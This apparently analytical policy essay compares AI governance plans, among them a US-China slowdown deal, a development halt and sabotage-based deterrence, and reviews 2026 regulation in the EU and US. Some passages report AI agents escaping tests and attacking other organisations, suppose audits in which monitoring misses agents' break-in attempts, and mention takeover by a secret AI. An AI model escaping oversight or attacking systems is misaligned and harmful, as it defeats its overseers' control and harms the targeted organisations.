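Plan A addresses the adoption problem more fully than any company's plan, because every licensed developer must follow the same rules. In the hypothetical race, the leader could spend four months on testing without losing its three-month lead. The company with impatient investors would face the same delay as its competitors, and the government-backed company would answer to a government that had signed the deal.

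The deal also lets both countries use safety methods that greatly reduce performance. For example, they could ban designs whose reasoning people can't read, even if those designs worked better, and use extra chips to make up for the lost performance.

Companies would also have to publish their research, though not their weights. Dozens of companies could then catch up with the frontier, and if one discovered a safety method, the others would learn of it immediately. But a company would have little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals could copy for free. The authors suggest subsidies, or patents that let the inventor deploy a more capable model for a while.

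Publication creates a more serious problem for non-proliferation, because researchers on a hidden project can read the same papers. One author compared three policies, assuming that half of all progress comes from ideas and data and half from computing power.

| Policy | Share of progress that leaks to hidden projects | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all research but keep weights secret | 38% | 90% |
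| Isolate inspectors for long periods and publish their redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolate inspectors and allow almost no communication | 7% | 0% |

The scenario uses the first policy, which relies on controlling chips and weights and largely gives up on keeping ideas secret. This is a reasonable choice if powerful AI continues to need enormous numbers of chips. The authors also have a political reason for it, since it would let independent researchers and smaller companies check what the most powerful developers were doing.

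### Who would hold the power?

The deal would require inspectors in chip factories and data centres for more than a decade, but it wouldn't require governments to watch ordinary computers, at least at first. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that the largest successful training run spread across different locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. The plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

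Alexander accepts that this reassurance is temporary, because chips and methods improve every year and a dangerous system might eventually run on a university's hardware. Stopping people from building one could then require measures that look authoritarian, so he wants the deal to achieve its purpose before that happens.

Authority over AI itself would be very concentrated. The United States and China would decide how capable anyone's AI could be, while other countries would get access, data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following rules they had little say in. Around 2040, once people were confident that the AI systems were aligned, they would give those systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders kept control of everyday policy. Publishing research and allowing dozens of companies would limit the power of any one company much more than the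 power of the two governments.

The politics are the plan's weakest part. Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside personal interest and greed. One reader objected that the scenario treats China as a single actor, although a deal that enriched Chinese citizens could still weaken the leaders who would have to sign it. The best answer is that these leaders might lose even more power if the United States won the race. Leaders have also started to discuss the subject, which helps. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting.

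### Halting, deterring or winning

Other plans that depend on governments propose many of the same tools for different ends. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out four scenarios. The institute is a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of the current AI race.

| Barnett and Scher's scenario | What governments do | Closest plan |
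|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, then agree to stop developing it | Plan S |
| US National Project | The United States races to build advanced AI and controls its development worldwide | Plan B |
| Light-Touch | Governments leave companies mostly alone | Plans C and D |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow each other down through sabotage and the fear of it | *Superintelligence Strategy* |

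Barnett and Scher prefer the first and consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in the other three. Their *off switch* is the combination of technology, law and institutions that would let countries stop dangerous AI activities together. Governments could build it before agreeing when to use it. Plan A also needs much of it in its first two years, including chip tracking and monitored data centres. A government can therefore start this work before deciding between a halt and a slowdown.

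In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence instead of consent. They expect that if one country tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. If every country expects this, none has a good reason to try. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*. To keep it stable, they recommend that countries make clear which actions would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

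The strategy treats non-proliferation separately, because threatening to attack data centres won't stop terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards in the models themselves. These measures cover non-proliferation fairly completely, but the strategy does little for adoption. Fear of attack may stop a country from racing to superintelligence, but it gives a developer just below that level no reason to use anyone's safety method. Rivals also have to agree roughly on when a project has become too dangerous, and a mistake could start a war.

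Plan B, in which the United States tries to widen its lead over China through sabotage, needs only one willing government. It would do more for adoption than Plan C, because the government could require every American developer to use the same method. The government could also help developers protect their weights from foreign spies. But China would have strong reasons to hide its projects, speed them up or retaliate. The reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* implies that China should sabotage a bid for dominance like Plan B. If Plan B succeeded anyway, one government would have more power than any government has had before.

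### Should development slow down or stop?

Plan S, the shutdown option in the scenario, would stop frontier development, perhaps for more than 25 years. The AI Futures Project calls it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. The project's main objection is that the agreement would probably break down eventually, and the world would then resume the race having learned little about aligning powerful AI.

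This argument depends heavily on how people use the extra years. One of the scenario's authors puts the chance of a great future at 95% after a ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A closely, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. The gap between the first two estimates comes from studying more capable systems, using them for safety research, and being able to accept inefficient but safer designs. These figures are guesses, and the 95% assumes that governments carry out a complicated plan well.

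A critic in the discussion doubted that regulators could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two. In the critic's invented example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI slightly better. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom are busy with other complaints, and other companies copy the technique before anyone acts. The critic contrasted methods with chips and factories, which are physical objects that governments can count.

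The alternative was to destroy many existing chips, the factories that make advanced ones, and the machines those factories depend on. The critic expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a broken deal. China's experience gives this estimate some support. Another commenter noted that China had been working on the most advanced chipmaking machines since about 2019 and still aimed to produce working chips with them by 2028.

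Kokotajlo thought this version of Plan S might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about secret projects, because 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a much bigger advantage in a world with few chips. The critic answered that chips tend to fail after about five years of use, that espionage would probably uncover the project, and that a secret AI would have far fewer robots and data centres to take over. The last point is strong, because Plan A fills the world with both. The disagreement is unresolved and depends on whether governments are better at controlling machines or research.

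### Would the deal last?

The authors estimate a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown collapses or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk were constant, that would be about 6.7% a year. The slowdown would then have a 71% chance of lasting five years but only an 18% chance of lasting 25, so a plan that needs decades would be much less likely to get the time it needs than one that needs ten years.

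The yearly risk may not be constant. It could fall as inspections become routine, or a new leader could withdraw from the deal in the first year. Among Alexander's precedents, the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

Plan A also makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous, because it lets countries build many more chips, all of which they can use to race if the deal fails. The researcher Tom Davidson compared this to piling up dry tinder. Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction* in response. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Neither could defend them if the deal collapsed, so each would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them, and both would be left with smaller reserves agreed in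 advance.

Hendrycks complained that this resembled his own deterrence proposal and that Plan A didn't cite it. The AI Futures Project called this an oversight and promised to add a footnote. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the threat of sabotage to prevent a dangerous project, while Plan A uses destruction to limit the damage after a treaty has failed. Plan A therefore requires both governments to blow up very valuable property during a crisis, when each would be tempted to keep some of it.

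### What if powerful AI stops needing so many chips?

All these plans become much harder to enforce if someone finds a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. One commenter thought researchers would probably discover and publish such a method if governments restricted only large data centres. The commenter wanted legal limits on sharing advanced AI research, similar to those on some military technology, and wanted Chinese officials to work inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones.

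Kokotajlo replied that Plan A does try to slow the search for better methods, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's dangers. He was open to stronger measures if there was enough political support and a way to limit their harm. Another participant objected to the commenter's proposal, arguing that if both governments knew about an extremely efficient method, each could run it secretly, and the deal would no longer protect either of them.

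Plan A expected publication to slow research, since a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy at once. Critics replied that being first is still profitable and that researchers like publishing. According to one participant, Romeo Dean, a co-author, has since agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. That makes the story about the Indian company more worrying, because Plan A then depends on regulators controlling research that everyone can read. Open-weight models add to the problem, since anyone could apply a published improvement to them.

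The remaining defence is that people have long looked for radically more efficient, brain-like designs without success, so a sudden discovery using little hardware seems unlikely in any given year. This is less reassuring the longer a deal has to last.

### The price of waiting

A delay could also cost lives, since advanced AI might cure diseases or help to prevent wars and pandemics. Alexander thinks this is a reason to limit any delay to decades, not centuries. His main reply is that Plan A would still produce enormous benefits in the 2030s, because people could use AI as capable as top experts long before anyone built superintelligence. In the scenario, every American receives a yearly payment that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

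These numbers assume economic growth far faster than any in history, and the authors acknowledge that mainstream economists expect growth to stay near 3% a year. But the case for Plan A doesn't depend on them, because if AI can cause a catastrophe, getting its benefits ten years late is much better than never getting them.

Plan A is harder to justify if superintelligence isn't coming soon. The deal would still have disrupted a major industry, probably caused a stock market crash and given two governments new powers that they might not surrender. Alexander dismisses this case too quickly when he says that if AI produces only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely before 2050 has good reason to reject Plan A, even if they find its reasoning sound.

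### When the forecasts leave no time to negotiate

In the scenario, governments have the necessary infrastructure ready in 2030. In November 2026 the authors decided that the world might not have until then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. After removing the part of the acceleration that AI had not caused, they concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, a speedup of that size had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

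All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

This is a serious problem for Plan A. If both governments had started developing the monitoring equipment on the day of the update, 10 November 2026, it would be ready between November 2027 and November 2028. One of the authors' simpler models predicts that the superhuman researcher will arrive in July or September 2027, depending on how the model treats uncertainty. By that forecast, the equipment would be two to sixteen months too late, even if negotiations took no time.

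Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. The pause would have to hold across rival companies for perhaps a year or more, much longer than any voluntary pause in 2026. Governments could help by starting with a complete stop, because an inspector can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than that it is doing only permitted research. When time is short, even people who prefer Plan A's slower climb in the long run have a reason to begin with something like Barnett and Scher's halt.

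A late start also makes hidden projects more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues warn that if American companies train a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. A secret project that started with either would have much less left to do, so the estimate of more than a decade would no longer apply.

The forecasts may be too early. The forecasters published them in a hurry and warned of possible errors, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. Tracking chips and developing monitoring equipment would be useful in either case, and the two governments could do both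 before deciding what they will eventually allow.

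## How much have governments done by the end of 2026?

By early December 2026, the European Union and the United States had both shown that they could interfere with a frontier developer's plans. The EU had begun to enforce binding safety rules, and the US government had made one company take its best models offline for 19 days. But neither had limited how quickly developers could build more capable systems, and neither could do much about a careless developer outside its reach.

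### The European Union's binding rules

The EU's AI Act is probably the strongest law on frontier developers in force. It applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm, including from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties began in 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

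The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself and tell a company to fix a problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order new safeguards against a wider danger only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that if a company offers commitments during talks about such a danger, the Commission can make them legally binding. That could hold the company to a promise it might otherwise rewrite.

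Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. A developer that would lose a three-month lead by complying might prefer to pay the fine, so the power to withdraw a model matters more.

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta still has to obey the law and show its compliance another way. This is a big advantage over the voluntary practices discussed earlier, which a company could avoid by not joining.

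Enforcement has been cautious so far. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal questions, covering security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

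The incidents also showed how limited the Commission's information is. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that she still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026)).

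The treatment of unreleased models is a more serious weakness. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the EU wouldn't apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. A developer's most dangerous system may be one it keeps to itself to automate AI research. On this reading, the EU could act after such a system had attacked a European company, but might have no say over whether the developer should have been running it.

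Critics also worry about how the Commission checks compliance. In an open letter to EU leaders, three campaign groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify computing use and test results (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Inspectors would need the same capacity to enforce a slowdown.

In the hypothetical race, the EU could put pressure on the rival whose investors are waiting for a product, because that company presumably wants European customers. The EU would have far less influence over the government-backed rival, which may not need to sell anything in Europe.

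### State laws and the attempt to limit them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, which is very little to a company that spends billions on computing power. The law doesn't let California block a model. New York has passed a similar law.

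The federal government is trying to limit state laws on AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and attached conditions to some broadband funding for states (FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*). The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A state considering tougher rules for frontier developers has to expect a similar challenge, although the Colorado law has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

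### A voluntary order, then a compulsory letter

American federal policy changed a great deal in 2026. In May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a process with three parts:

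1. The NSA decides, using classified tests of cyber capability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose which partners get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so it wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developer but was mediocre at hacking.

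The order does more for defence. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate fixes, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Such organisations tend to patch slowly, so this could help them make better use of the months before an open model catches up.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did compel a developer. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that another American company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which gave access to their full cyber capabilities.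 Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted in July that Fable had returned with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

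The episode is the best evidence that a government can stop a frontier model quickly. No new law was necessary, and the company complied the same day. Yet the legal basis is doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had not treated remote access to software as an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to. Officials can use such an informal power quickly, but the next official can use it just as easily against a careful company that the government dislikes.

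It also did nothing about models from other countries. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. At the G7 summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. A foreign customer worried about this might move to a downloadable Chinese model, which no government can withdraw. Chinese models already handled about 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models.

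### Is the American system still voluntary?

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. That seems right, but because the licensing system is unwritten, it binds only the companies that officials choose to contact.

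The government finished its early-access framework in August and decided not to publish it. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out. While officials review a model, the developer has to limit employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. These precautions are useful against theft, at least for 30 days.

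De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, but wants the government to publish the thresholds. The government did this for decades with encryption. Companies knew which key lengths triggered export controls, even though the government's own methods stayed secret. Published thresholds would help adoption, because a company can't prepare for a standard it isn't allowed to read. They might also make the rules harder to bend for political reasons.

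### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. They agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

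The accord originally had no dates. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies accepted these:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

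The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is also no government-appointed auditor or common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, so the December deadline requires little of them. It may change more at Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

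Suppose one of these auditors finds that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to break into other systems. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the problem is fixed. But the accord doesn't stop the company from training its next model in the meantime, and the government has no agreed penalty if the committee does nothing.

The accord may help adoption most through its six signatories' promise to meet regularly and develop shared standards. If one of them found a good safety method, it could present the method to five important competitors at these meetings. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

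### Bills that would let the government block a model

Representative Lori Trahan complained in the spring that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems (Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). Congress hasn't passed any of the several proposals that would change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

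- Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the independent plans, because it could restrain development as well as release. It also has a Republican supporter. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going further and banning superintelligent AI.

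A federal law became more likely in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The president, who wants companies to police themselves, could still veto it. Supporters also disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones. The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, but the policy writer Dean Ball, who agreed with Trahan that Congress should act, thought a federal law on frontier development should override state laws.

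### International proposals

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use that role to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A shared duty to disclose incidents would help the many countries that now learn about them from American companies or newspapers. The compact is still a proposal, and Burnham has indicated that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes a law on AI.

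According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity in the new Congress but expected progress to take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

The United States and China matter most here, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. AI is on the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, but neither government has publicly accepted a limit on its own developers as part of a deal. Their disputes over chips and distillation also give each a reason to suspect the other's motives.

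### Which plan does the present resemble?

The current situation looks most like the AI Futures Project's Plan C. Anthropic and OpenAI have paused some of their work for safety, while governments do little to restrain other developers. For developers that haven't slowed down, the situation is hard to distinguish from Plan D.

Some parts of Plan C+ are in place. The EU can withdraw a model from its market, and the American government can at least delay a release. Plan B would require the United States to use its lead over China to make time for safety work, but so far it has mostly tried to protect that lead. Plan A's joint inspections and chip tracking haven't begun.

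However, political will can grow quickly. In December 2025 the administration was fighting state AI laws, and by the following June it was deciding who could use Anthropic's models. Alarming events seem to have caused much of the change, especially the hacking abilities of Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. This is encouraging for people who hope warnings will move governments, but hacking is one of the easiest dangers to demonstrate, and officials have nothing comparable to react to when a model only seems trustworthy.

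The table treats the bills and international proposals as if they had taken effect.

| Measure | Legal force | Help with adoption | Help with non-proliferation | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Requires all providers of the most advanced models to manage severe risks | Can remove a model from the EU market, but can't recall downloaded copies | Developers that don't offer models in the EU, and probably models still in testing |
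| California's SB 53 | Binding | Makes large developers follow their own published frameworks | Very little | Smaller developers, and foreign ones that don't operate in California |
| June order and August framework | Voluntary on paper | Tests some models, but against secret standards | Delays wide access and protects models during review | Open models, less advanced developers and all foreign developers that don't take part |
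| Export-control letters | Compulsory, but open to legal challenge | None directly | Can cut off access to an American model within a day | Developers outside American jurisdiction, and weights already published |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Brings in auditors and a forum for shared standards | Asks companies to control hacking by their own models | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and every Chinese developer |
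| Bills in Congress | Proposed | Could hold every major American developer to the same tests | Could block a dangerous release | Foreign developers that don't need the American market |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Could spread independent checks and incident reporting | Little, unless countries add controls on chips or weights | Countries that don't join, and possibly developers in countries that join but don't enforce it |
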